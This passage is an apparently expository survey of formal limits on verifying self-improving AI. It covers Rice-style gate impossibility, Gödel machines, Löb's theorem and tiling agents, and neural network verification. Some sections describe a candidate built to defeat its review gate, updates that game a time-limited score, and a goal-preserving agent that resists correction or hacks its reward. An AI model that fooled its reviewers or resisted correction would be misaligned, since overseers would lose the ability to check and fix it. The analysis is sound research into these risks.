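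Agarwal's second argument is supposed to hold even if P = NP. Suppose a system takes a number between 0 and 1 as input and outputs 1 when that number exceeds a threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those two numbers. A verifier that tries n inputs leaves an untested gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide somewhere. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned lies in the middle of that gap, a sound verifier has to reject aligned systems across a range of thresholds at least half as wide as the gap.

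The arithmetic is right, but the argument shows a limit of testing rather than of proof, because it assumes that the verifier can only test the system. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, including θ, so the verifier can read that θ is 0.04 and compare it with 0.05 without trying any inputs.

Agarwal's experiment is no stronger. A bound-computing method certified a small network on 49 per cent of the region where its output was supposed to be at least 0.5, but was inconclusive when tested on 64 per cent or more. Agarwal reports only 95 per cent accuracy for the network on a grid of inputs, so the network may have violated the requirement in part of the region. If it did, it was correct not to certify the whole region.

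*The Alignment Trap* (2025), whose subtitle refers to complexity barriers, goes further. It presents five arguments and describes each as enough to show that alignment is impossible, even when some error is acceptable. A complexity barrier can't show that, because it limits only how quickly a verifier can handle the worst cases. A system can be aligned, and even have a short proof of it, however hard other systems are to check.

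Gumbau Mezquita makes a more technical mistake about running time. Some specifications are PSPACE-hard to check even in finite environments, meaning that checking them is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Gumbau Mezquita infers that, if P ≠ PSPACE, no sub-exponential procedure exists for them. But P ≠ PSPACE excludes only polynomial-time procedures. A procedure could still take 2^√n steps on a problem of size n, which eventually exceeds every polynomial but is far less than 2ⁿ. For n = 10,000, 2^√n is about 10³⁰ and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹⁰.

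Researchers used to rule out procedures of that sort by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with at most three variables each. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked Lean proof and that researchers soon found simpler ones.

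This doesn't make verification fast. P versus NP is still open, 10³⁰ steps is still far too many, and PSPACE-hard problems may be harder than 3-SAT. But anyone who claims that verification must take exponential time now needs an argument that doesn't rely on the hypothesis. Undecidability results are unaffected, because they hold however much time the verifier has.

### A candidate that defeats its gate

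A self-improving agent goes through a cycle in which something proposes a changed version and a gate decides whether to install it. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether a gate can accept every improvement and nothing else. They give a program a score of 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and a score of 0 otherwise. A gate is sound if it accepts only candidates that score higher than the current agent, and complete if it accepts every such candidate.

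Suppose the current agent scores 0. The candidate that defeats the gate works as follows:

1. It runs the gate on the current agent and on its own code.
2. If the gate accepts, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, it outputs 1.

If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate therefore scores 0 and is no improvement, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects the candidate, the candidate scores 1 and the gate has rejected an improvement, so it isn't complete. The candidate always halts because the gate does. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code, and programmers write short programs, called quines, that print their own text.

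Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that is good if rejected and bad if accepted. This resembles the practical worry that a system able to predict what its reviewer will accept can aim for acceptance instead of real improvement. The construction also works for other scores, such as expected reward in some environment, as long as the score depends only on the function a program computes and at least two programs have different, comparable scores.

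Moser and colleagues prove that a gate also can't be guaranteed to find one improvement in a list of proposals that contains any, even if it doesn't have to judge every candidate and can read the code of the program that generates the list. In their proof, the generator proposes one special candidate, followed by endless copies of the current agent. The special candidate runs the gate on this generator, then outputs 0 if the gate chooses it and 1 if not. If the gate chooses the special candidate, it gets something that scores 0. If it doesn't, the special candidate is a real improvement, and the gate has either reported that the list contains none or returned a useless copy.

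Letting the gate use randomness doesn't help. Suppose it flips coins and is wrong with probability at most one third on every pair of programs. If it halts for every sequence of flips, there are only finitely many sequences to consider for each pair. A deterministic program can simulate them all, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if that is at least one half. This program would be a sound and complete gate, which the candidate above rules out.

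Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, because a person isn't an algorithm that the candidate can run. So they don't rule out human review, though they don't show that human reviewers are reliable.

Moser and colleagues formalise in Lean the theorems on gates and searchers and the positive result below. They give ordinary written proofs for randomised gates and for the drift described after that.

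### What time limits restore, and what they miss

The positive result needs limits on the number of steps each program runs (T), the number of proposals (B), and the time taken to generate each proposal. The searcher runs the current agent for T steps, then each proposal in turn for the same number of steps. It returns the first proposal that does better than the current agent within that limit, or reports that none does. The search always halts, and any proposal it returns is an improvement as measured by the time-limited score. If every proposal is generated in time and at least one is an improvement by that score, the searcher finds one.

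The earlier trick no longer works, because the special candidate has to run the searcher inside itself. The searcher takes more than T steps, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0. The limits can depend on the programs, as long as the searcher can calculate them beforehand.

Moser and colleagues extend the result to agents that interact with an environment. This requires finitely many actions and observations, a fixed number of rounds, a time limit for each decision, and a world model in which all probabilities and rewards are computable fractions. The searcher can then calculate expected reward exactly by going through every possible history. With 10 possible observations and 20 rounds, there may be 10²⁰ histories, so the problem is again decidable but can take a great deal of computation.

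Soundness for a time-limited score doesn't protect the true score. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which the first rises and the second falls at every step. For example, take six tasks, and suppose the first agent solves all of them, but too slowly for the time limit. Each successor speeds up one task and gives up on another:

| Agent | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Time-limited score | True score |
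|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After 2 updates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After 3 updates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In general, a chain of k updates on 2k tasks raises the time-limited score from 0 to k and halves the true score. No candidate is designed to fool the gate, and none runs the gate's code. A support agent could get worse in this way if its gate counted only requests resolved within ten minutes, since each update could resolve easy requests faster and abandon some difficult ones.

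Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger time limit, which would reveal the loss. They leave open how fast the true score can fall if the proposer adapts to the schedule. Another remedy is to require a proof that the successor can still solve, however slowly, every task its predecessor solved. This would block all three updates in the table because no such proof exists for any of them.

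### Whether safety survives the next modification

Gumbau Mezquita considers a different question about change. Instead of comparing the scores of two agents, a verifier has to predict whether an update rule will preserve safety. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem has these hypotheses:

- Safety is a non-trivial property of the function that a program computes, and a program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe.
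- The update rule is an algorithm that always halts and turns the code of any program into the code of its successor.
- If two programs compute the same function, their successors also compute the same function as each other.
- The successor of a program that never outputs anything is unsafe, and at least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

Under these hypotheses, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the update leaves its status unchanged, from safe to safe or from unsafe to unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property. The third hypothesis ensures that the property depends only on the function the program computes. The property is non-trivial because, by the fourth hypothesis, the silent program has it and some safe program lacks it.

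The proof assumes that a program that does nothing is unsafe. This is odd, since such a program satisfies every safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense. But the assumption is unnecessary, because the proof requires only that the update change the status of some functions and not of others.

Gumbau Mezquita uses this theorem to argue for a much broader claim, that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. Certified systems would therefore have to be narrow, and a general, self-modifying AI could never be certified. The claim doesn't follow, as the paper's own example shows. There, a program is safe if it gives an output for every input. The update rule keeps the program's answer to the input 0 and makes the successor run forever on every other input. This example satisfies all the theorem's hypotheses. But every successor is unsafe,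 so an algorithm that always answers "no" correctly predicts whether a program known to be safe will stay safe. The undecidable question is whether the original program was safe, and the broader claim is about programs already known to be safe.

Other update rules make it undecidable whether a program known to be safe will have a safe successor. Suppose the rule treats the agent's numerical answer to input 0 as the code of some program. The successor behaves like its predecessor, except that on input n it runs forever if the encoded program halts within n steps. The successor is therefore safe exactly when the encoded program never halts, and the agent's answer could encode any program. This limit applies to methods that must work for every starting agent under an unrestricted rule.

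The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from certifying a particular system that keeps changing. Suppose each update to the refund agent changes how it writes replies, but no update can change the guard or give the agent another way to move money. The agent may compute a new function after every update, without end. Induction over updates as well as steps still proves that refunds never exceed payments. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges in a later passage that the theorem may not apply if the rule permits only a small, fixed set of changes, though the system would lose some capacity for self-improvement. That exception contradicts the claim that only unchanging systems can have lasting certificates.

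### A gate that requires a proof

The set of permitted changes doesn't have to be small. A proposer can suggest any successor, provided that the gate installs only those that come with a proof of safety and otherwise keeps the current agent. The gate always halts because it only checks whether the attached proof is valid. It doesn't have to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. If the proof system is sound and the first agent is safe, every later agent is safe too. In Gumbau Mezquita's terms, no safe program has an unsafe successor once the gate is part of the update rule, so the last hypothesis of the theorem fails.

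The drawback is that the gate rejects some safe successors. Moser and colleagues show that, for their score, such a gate misses infinitely many real improvements. Proving an improvement requires proving that the current agent scores 0, which may be because it never halts. No algorithm can list all pairs of programs where the second improves on the first, since that would require listing programs that never halt. But an algorithm can list every pair for which a proof exists, by generating all possible proofs, so some improvements must be unprovable. If there were only finitely many of these, adding them to the algorithm's list would make it complete, which is impossible, so there must be infinitely many.

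The fact that there are infinitely many of them doesn't show how many are useful improvements. A developer can often choose a version that is easy to prove safe. For the refund agent, this might be a version that sends every payment through the guard. The gate would refuse a version that contacts the bank directly, even if it never overpaid, but the shop would lose little. Much more could be lost with changes to a neural network, where nobody may know how to state the desired property, let alone prove it.

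Gumbau Mezquita has two further arguments against gates, but neither applies to a gate that requires a proof. One is that any bounded verifier will keep approving some sequence of agents that misbehave outside the cases it has examined. Gumbau Mezquita proves this for "faithful" verifiers, which must approve whenever the behaviour they observe is correct. A gate that requires a proof isn't faithful, because it can reject an agent whose observed behaviour is correct. Gumbau Mezquita dismisses unfaithful verifiers because they reject some safe systems, but any sound gate is incomplete in this way.

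The other argument is that a supervisor of a general AI would have to be a general AI itself, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. That may be true of a supervisor that must understand everything the AI does. But a proof checker can be a few thousand lines long, never modify itself, and still check proofs about programs vastly larger than itself.

The checker stays fixed unless a successor replaces it. An agent that may rewrite its own checker has to establish that the proofs the new checker accepts are trustworthy, but by Löb's theorem a consistent proof system cannot, in general, prove that what it proves is true.

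## Whether an agent can prove its successors trustworthy

When a gate uses a fixed checker, no update may change that checker. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program without that restriction. A Gödel machine may rewrite any of its own code, including the part that decides whether to accept rewrites, as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

### The Gödel machine

The machine's state is a string of bits that holds a clock, the latest input and output, and the program itself. Initially, the program consists of an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the outside world and can be quite crude, and a proof searcher. The proof searcher runs many short programs that each try to produce a new version of the code and a proof that switching to it is worthwhile. These short programs can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as "append axiom number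 n" or "apply rule k to lines m and n", so they cannot add an invalid step.

The axioms describe what each hardware instruction does, the initial program, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and the rewards and costs. They also define a utility function u, usually the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. The machine switches to new code only after proving a target theorem of this form:

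**u(switch at time t) > u(keep searching at time t)**

For example, suppose 100 steps remain, the current code earns 1 unit of reward per step, and in 10 steps the searcher would find a rewrite that earns 5 per step. Waiting for that rewrite is worth 10 × 1 + 90 × 5 = 460. Now suppose the searcher finds a rewrite that earns 2 per step. If this rewrite keeps the searcher running, switching is worth 10 × 2 + 90 × 5 = 470, and the target theorem is true. If it deletes the searcher, switching is worth only 100 × 2 = 200, and the target theorem is false. Schmidhuber calls a proved switch globally optimal because the alternative, continuing to search, already includes every rewrite that the machine would find later.

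The guarantee is relative to the utility function and the axioms. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but in general they also have to be true. If the refund agent were a Gödel machine with an axiom that nobody else issues refunds, it could prove that it should stop checking the bank's records, because that saves time. The axiom is consistent but false, since staff sometimes issue refunds through the bank's website.

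The machine also ignores any improvement that it can't prove. Schmidhuber thinks this shouldn't worry us, because people can't do much either when no proof exists. But people often test a change and then adopt it without proof.

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. The axioms would have to describe the environment well enough to compare two possible futures, and the search takes too long. Schmidhuber's searcher is optimal up to a constant factor, but that factor is roughly one divided by the probability of producing the right proof-generating program by picking its instructions at random. For a program of 50 instructions, each chosen from 16 kinds, the factor is about 16⁵⁰, or 10⁶⁰. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), practical self-improving systems have replaced the proofs with statistical approximations. The Darwin Gödel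 Machine, for example, relies on external benchmarks.

Even with unlimited time and true axioms, the machine would generally have to prove that its own proofs are reliable before it could justify speeding up its proof searcher. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of making part of the searcher twice as fast. But a faster searcher carries out later rewrites sooner, and in general this is an advantage only if the rewrites it proves useful really are useful.

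### Löb's theorem

Let T be a theory that includes basic arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. To rely on its own proofs in general, an agent that reasons in T would need T to prove □φ → φ, meaning "if T proves φ, then φ", for every sentence φ. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T proves this only for sentences it already proves, so T cannot prove it for every sentence unless T is inconsistent.

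The derivation uses three facts about provability. If T proves A, then T also proves □A. T proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B. And T proves □A → □□A. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ for some φ. By the same trick that lets a program print its own text, we can construct a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → φ. Then:

1. T proves L → (□L → φ), by the construction of L.
2. T therefore proves □L → (□□L → □φ), by the first two facts.
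3. T proves □L → □□L, so it also proves □L → □φ.
4. By the assumption that T proves □φ → φ, T proves □L → φ.
5. This is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. T therefore proves □L and, by line 4, φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", then T is inconsistent.

The problem also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences. Most models of agents in game theory and computer science are based on these logics. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the inconsistency.

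Limiting the length of proofs does not remove the problem either, although time limits made the searches in the previous section decidable. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states a bounded version of the theorem. Suppose a theory proves, for all large k, that if φ(k) has a proof of length at most k, then φ(k) is true. Then for all sufficiently large k such a proof exists. The paper applies this result to a program that cooperates only if it finds a short enough proof that its partner will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate, because finding a proof that they will cooperate makes them do so.

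### Three generations of a cautious agent

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-modifying agents in 2013. They called these agents "tiling agents" because a good design should repeat from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor. Their agent takes an action only if its theory T proves that the action is safe.

Suppose this agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory T. The agent can prove that the successor will take an action b only if □Safe(b), but to approve the successor, it must prove Safe(b). Since it doesn't know which actions will come up, it must prove □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every b, including a refund of 1,000 dollars on an 80-dollar order. The Löbian obstacle is that, by Löb's theorem, T would then prove that this refund is safe.

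Proving a successor safe by predicting each of its actions in advance would defeat the purpose of building a smarter one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper in which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares argue that an agent able to predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The agent therefore has to reason about those actions more abstractly, which they call Vingean reflection. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. People could justifiably believe that it was trying to win from the way it searched through possible games, without working out its exact moves.

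An agent can, however, trust a theory weaker than its own. Let T₀ be PA. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that every action T₀ proves safe is safe, and let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axiom about T₁.

| Agent | Acts on proofs in | Can approve a successor that acts on proofs in |
|---|---|---|
| First | T₂ | T₁ or T₀ |
| Second | T₁ | T₀ |
| Third | T₀ | Only theories weaker than T₀ |

Suppose the third agent proves in T₀ that a $30 refund is safe and issues it. The second agent didn't foresee this refund, but it could approve the third agent because T₁ includes the axiom about T₀'s safety proofs. The first agent approved the second in the same way, treating "build the third agent" as another action that T₁ had to prove safe. The third agent can't approve a copy of itself.

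Starting with a stronger theory only postpones this. An agent's theory may cover every theory on the endless list T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, but the agent must still choose a particular one for its successor, and later generations then move down the list to T₀ in finitely many steps. Each generation also loses some mathematics. *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) explains that PA may prove that it has a proof of F(n) for every number n, and still be unable to prove "for every n, F(n)". Adding an axiom that PA's proofs are true makes that statement provable, so an agent that gives up the axiom can lose the theorem too.

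### Ways for an agent to approve its own kind

A forum post, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, reduces the problem to a program that must answer either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts a given program as its successor. The program wins if it accepts the chocolate and every program in every chain of successors it can start does too. To avoid questions about computing time, the post lets the program look up whether Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves a given sentence.

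A program that accepts only exact copies of itself wins, and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, but the program can never improve. A program that accepts a program Y when Peano Arithmetic proves that Y wins can't accept itself.

Relaxing the test so that X accepts Y when PA proves "if X wins, then Y wins" would make X accept every successor, including those that refuse chocolate. If X accepts Y, then by definition X can win only if Y does. A proof of "if X wins, then Y wins" would therefore make it true, so by Löb's theorem PA proves it for every Y.

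The post's solution counts generations. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses, and so on. X accepts Y if PA proves, for every n, that if X can't lose within n steps then neither can Y. X accepts itself, because the statement is then trivial. The disastrous argument no longer works, because if X accepts Y, the safety of X for n + 1 steps ensures the safety of Y for only n steps, one fewer than the criterion requires.

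We can prove by induction that X wins. X accepts the chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. If PA's proofs are true, no Y that X accepts can lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two, and so on. But PA can't prove that its own proofs are true, so X never proves that it wins, and the person who wrote X has to prove it instead.

In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) redefines a good program as one that accepts chocolate and accepts only successors that the theory proves are good. A program that accepts successors only after finding such a proof meets this definition automatically. The theory can prove this, so the program accepts a copy of itself.

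Payor says that the idea is at least 13 years old and calls it brittle. The program rejects a variant that accepts Y after finding a proof that a proof of Y's goodness exists, because getting from "provably provable" to "provable" requires the missing trust. The new definition also guarantees less than the old one, since concluding that every later program will actually accept chocolate requires assuming that what the theory proves is true.

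Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) present two solutions that change the theory. One uses an endless sequence of theories, each with an axiom of trust in the next. To avoid inconsistency, the axiom in theory number n applies only if n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. If set theory is consistent, every number meets this condition, and the first theory can prove this for each number separately. But the first theory also proves that some number fails the condition, and therefore that set theory is inconsistent, which mathematicians have no reason to believe.

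According to the forum post *Vingean Reflection*, this solution is also vulnerable to the procrastination paradox. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) derives the paradox in a model based on formal logic. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, and it doesn't matter when. It reasons that its successor will press it, so it does nothing. Each successor reasons the same way, and none of them ever presses the button. Eventually pressing the button is a liveness property, so proving it requires a quantity that shrinks but can't shrink forever, which the endless sequence of theories doesn't provide.

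The other solution, Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, lets parent and successor use the same theory, so the theory doesn't weaken from one generation to the next. It adds a constant κ to the theory, a whole number whose value the axioms leave open. If κ is above 0 and the theory proves φ, the agent may conclude φ with κ − 1 in place of κ. The agent acts once it has proved that everything will stay safe for κ steps. If its successor acts one step later on the same kind of proof, the first agent can infer κ − 1 safe steps from that point. Including the step in between, that makes κ safe steps.

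The theory is consistent because any whole number can serve as κ. People outside the system can therefore take κ to be as large as they like. But the agent proves safety only for an unspecified number of steps, and it isn't clear what κ should mean to an agent with a real task.

In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented this approach in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic, which allows statements about all properties as well as all objects. Their software produces theorems of the form □φ → φ, but it must also assume that an extremely large infinite set exists, in which to build a model of the logic. The version for agents that replace themselves needs an infinite hierarchy of such sets. A machine checks the proofs, but the justification for trusting the logic comes from assumptions stronger than the logic itself.

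### Settling for high probability

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) presents the two failures as a dilemma. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent, while agents that trust them without a reason tend to put tasks off forever. One response is to give up certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning.

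An early attempt from MIRI, announced in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, lets an agent assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. The agent can know its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, but not exactly, which prevents self-referential sentences from causing a contradiction. Demski and colleagues note that no computer could feasibly run the system.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, can run on a computer, though not in any practical amount of time. It assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it calculates, so that nobody with limited computing power can make unlimited money by betting against it at limited risk. It also has a form of self-trust. Given that its future self will assign a claim a probability of 0.9, it now assigns the claim a probability close to 0.9.

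Löb's theorem rules out this kind of deference for an agent that relies on proofs, but here it holds only in the limit. Payor points out in the discussion below the 2025 post that the disturbances are guaranteed only to be finite in total, not to end by any particular date. Demski and colleagues add that the early probabilities can be almost anything. A single misjudged successor could do damage long before the theorem becomes useful.

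Demski and colleagues study whether an agent would want to modify itself. Their agent uses updateless decision theory, which means that in each situation it takes the action it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. For example, it expects its future self to choose the best reply to tomorrow's customer, so it has no reason to rewire itself today to force a particular reply.

The theorem requires strong assumptions. Each modification can change only one response, and the environment must not reward or punish the agent for how it thinks. The agent must also estimate correctly how good its future choice will be without knowing what that choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that it nearly violates the principle behind Vingean reflection. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint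 Argmax* shows that if the estimate is off by ε, a self-modification can look better than the alternatives by at most ε. This bound helps only if ε shrinks as the agent learns, which the argument doesn't establish.

In *seeking collaborators*, a call for help with this research, Demski reports having "lost interest" in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious. Demski would rather prove properties of a whole system than a safety statement about every action, but still expects Löb-like reasoning to matter for cooperation between agents. The probabilistic approach avoids the false theorems and the unexplained κ, but Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches, and none yet covers an agent with realistic limits on its reasoning.

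### When an agent has reason to keep its goals

An agent that reasons well could still build a successor with different goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prove in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that whether it does depends on how it evaluates the future. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and earns rewards for winning. A bug in the interface lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every situation the maximum score of 1.

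Suppose the agent multiplies the value of each further step by 0.9, so the highest possible total is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose also that good play is worth 6 by the original utility function, and that a modified agent, which no longer cares about its moves, would earn only 1. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent:

| Kind of agent | How it evaluates the future | Keep the goal | Change the goal |
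|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its current utility function, as if its later choices will not change | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its current utility function, with its later choices predicted correctly | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent to such changes, so it may change itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) had shown that an agent will not modify itself if it requires a strict gain in value to do so. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes even if it breaks ties arbitrarily.

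The theorem doesn't rule out the realistic agent hacking the chess program so that it reports wins. The agent's refusal to change its goal can also be a serious problem. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, the agent resists correction for the same reason that it refuses to change its goal. If they meant the utility function to change as the agent learned what people want, the agent has a reason to stop learning.

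Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows the consequences of every modification and chooses perfectly. Such an agent never has to ask whether what its successor proves is true, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. The theorem describes what a perfect reasoner would want, but doesn't address whether a limited one could establish that its successor wants the same.

### Where the obstacle applies

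Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but studied proofs as the best available formal model of abstract reasoning. The obstacle applies in full when an agent has to approve whatever its successor may later conclude, but many useful guarantees don't require such approval.

The refund guard, for example, adds 50 and 40 and compares the total with 80, rather than searching for a proof that 50 + 40 ≤ 80 and relying on it. PA can therefore prove that a particular piece of guard code keeps refunds within payments, however sophisticated the policy behind it becomes.

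Some properties are too complicated to check by calculation, so the gate has to require proofs. It can still avoid the obstacle if its checker stays fixed. Suppose each new version of an agent must come with a proof in T₀ that its own actions are safe, and no version can alter the checker. Someone reasoning in T₁ can then prove that every version is safe, because T₁ includes the axiom that whatever T₀ proves safe is safe. One step up from T₀ is enough for any number of generations. The agents in the three-generation example used up a step each time because they had to prove that their successors would judge later successors correctly. Here the checker does all of that checking, and the trusted base now includes the axiom about T₀'s safety proofs.

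An agent may even be able to replace the checker safely. If the new checker is just faster, the agent can prove that it accepts only proofs that the old one accepts, without proving that either accepts only proofs of true statements. Löb's theorem becomes an obstacle when the new checker has stronger axioms. T₀ can't prove that what T₁ proves about safety is true, so a person, or something else outside the agent, has to decide whether to accept the new axiom.

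## Proofs about trained networks and about training

A gate that requires proofs can approve a successor only if somebody can prove something about it, and in most AI agents the successor contains a neural network. A network is in one way ideal for proof, because it is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple functions whose output for any input is exactly defined. But the proof of a program like seL4 can follow the reasons engineers had for writing each part. Training produces thousands or billions of numbers with no such reasons behind them, so a verifier has to work from the numbers.

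### Bounding a two-neuron network

Suppose the shop uses a tiny network to suggest compensation when a parcel arrives at the wrong time. The input x is the number of days by which the parcel was late, from −1 (a day early) to 1 (a day late). The network has two hidden neurons, each of which applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers alone:

**h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = 10h₁ + 10h₂**

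The output y is an amount in dollars, and the shop wants a proof that it never exceeds 15.

Interval bound propagation covers every x between −1 and 1, which testing can't do, by calculating a range for each neuron from the ranges of its inputs. Here h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 20. This bound is sound but too loose to prove the claim. The true maximum is 10 because h₁ and h₂ are never active together, but the method treats them as if they could vary separately.

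Branch and bound splits the range and bounds y on each part separately. For x between −1 and 0, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 1, so y is at most 10. For x between 0 and 1, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1, so y is at most 10. The two halves cover every case, which completes the proof. If the shop's limit were 8 dollars, both halves would remain undecided, and the verifier would split them further or look for a counterexample, such as x = 0.9, which gives 9 dollars.

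A better bound makes the split unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never more than (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never more than (1 − x)/2. Then y is at most 5(1 + x) + 5(1 − x), and the x terms cancel to leave 10. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verifiers combine linear bounds like these with branch and bound.

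Splitting eventually settles any question of this kind about a ReLU network, because once the verifier fixes which neurons are active, the network is a linear function, which is easy to bound. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of active and inactive. Verifiers rule out most combinations in large groups, though no known method is fast in the worst case.

### What current verifiers can settle

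Reluplex, a solver that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, made this approach practical for small networks. It adapts a standard algorithm for linear inequalities and splits on a neuron only when necessary. The researchers tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. Some of their checks took seconds, some took days, and some never finished.

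The 2026 competition still includes ACAS Xu, but allows less than two minutes for each check. Its main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94 per cent), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from the 16 that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted for the previous year in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

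The networks have between about 100 and 138 million parameters, but the size of a network says little without the property:

| Network | Parameters | What the verifier has to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller with a model of the drone | 275 | The controller keeps the modelled drone stable within a region |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a 30-dimensional box gets the same label |
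| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice meets a rule for whole ranges of the five inputs |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing each colour value in one image by up to 1/255 of its range never changes the label |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to an image, from one pixel to all of them, never change the label |

The figure of 94 per cent doesn't measure how often verification would succeed on an arbitrary network. People who design verifiers propose many of the problems, participants vote on which sets to include, and several sets leave out problems that are too easy. The vision transformers have only two or three layers, to give verifiers a chance of succeeding, and they label only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

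Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One of the competition's classifiers labels 57 per cent of its test images correctly. For 35 per cent of the images, the label is correct and α,β-CROWN could prove that it stays the same when each colour value changes by up to 8/255. Across six such networks, about 5 per cent of 60,000 checks were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

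Pollack's question about what a formal statement means is harder here than the arithmetic. A robustness proof for one photograph covers only a tiny region around that photograph. The same difficulty arises with language. One version of the sentence classifier has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, since European law requires chatbots to answer that honestly. Its designers generated many rewordings of each such question and used a language model to turn each rewording into a list of 30 numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The verifier then has to prove that the classifier gives the right label throughout the smallest box that contains all these points. A user may still find a wording that falls outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, which is far larger than the classifier.

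### Trusting the verifier

Anyone can check a verifier's counterexample by running the network on it. But when a verifier reports that a property holds, it usually doesn't produce a proof that a small checker could examine, so trusting the result means trusting the verifier.

Ladner and colleagues list 94 results from the competition's fourth-placed tool that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, 58 from another tool, and one from the winner. Agate had 955, which its developer attributed partly to a last-minute bug. The organisers deduct 150 points for an incorrect result and award 10 for a correct one. Some problems are designed to catch unsound tools. One set has counterexamples hidden where the usual searches don't find them, and another encodes logic puzzles with known answers as networks.

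The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. Its developers wrote it in two months using Claude Code. The lack of recorded errors is good evidence that the tool works, but it comes from testing. With a checkable proof for each verdict, it wouldn't matter how the code was written. The organisers hope eventually to require such proofs.

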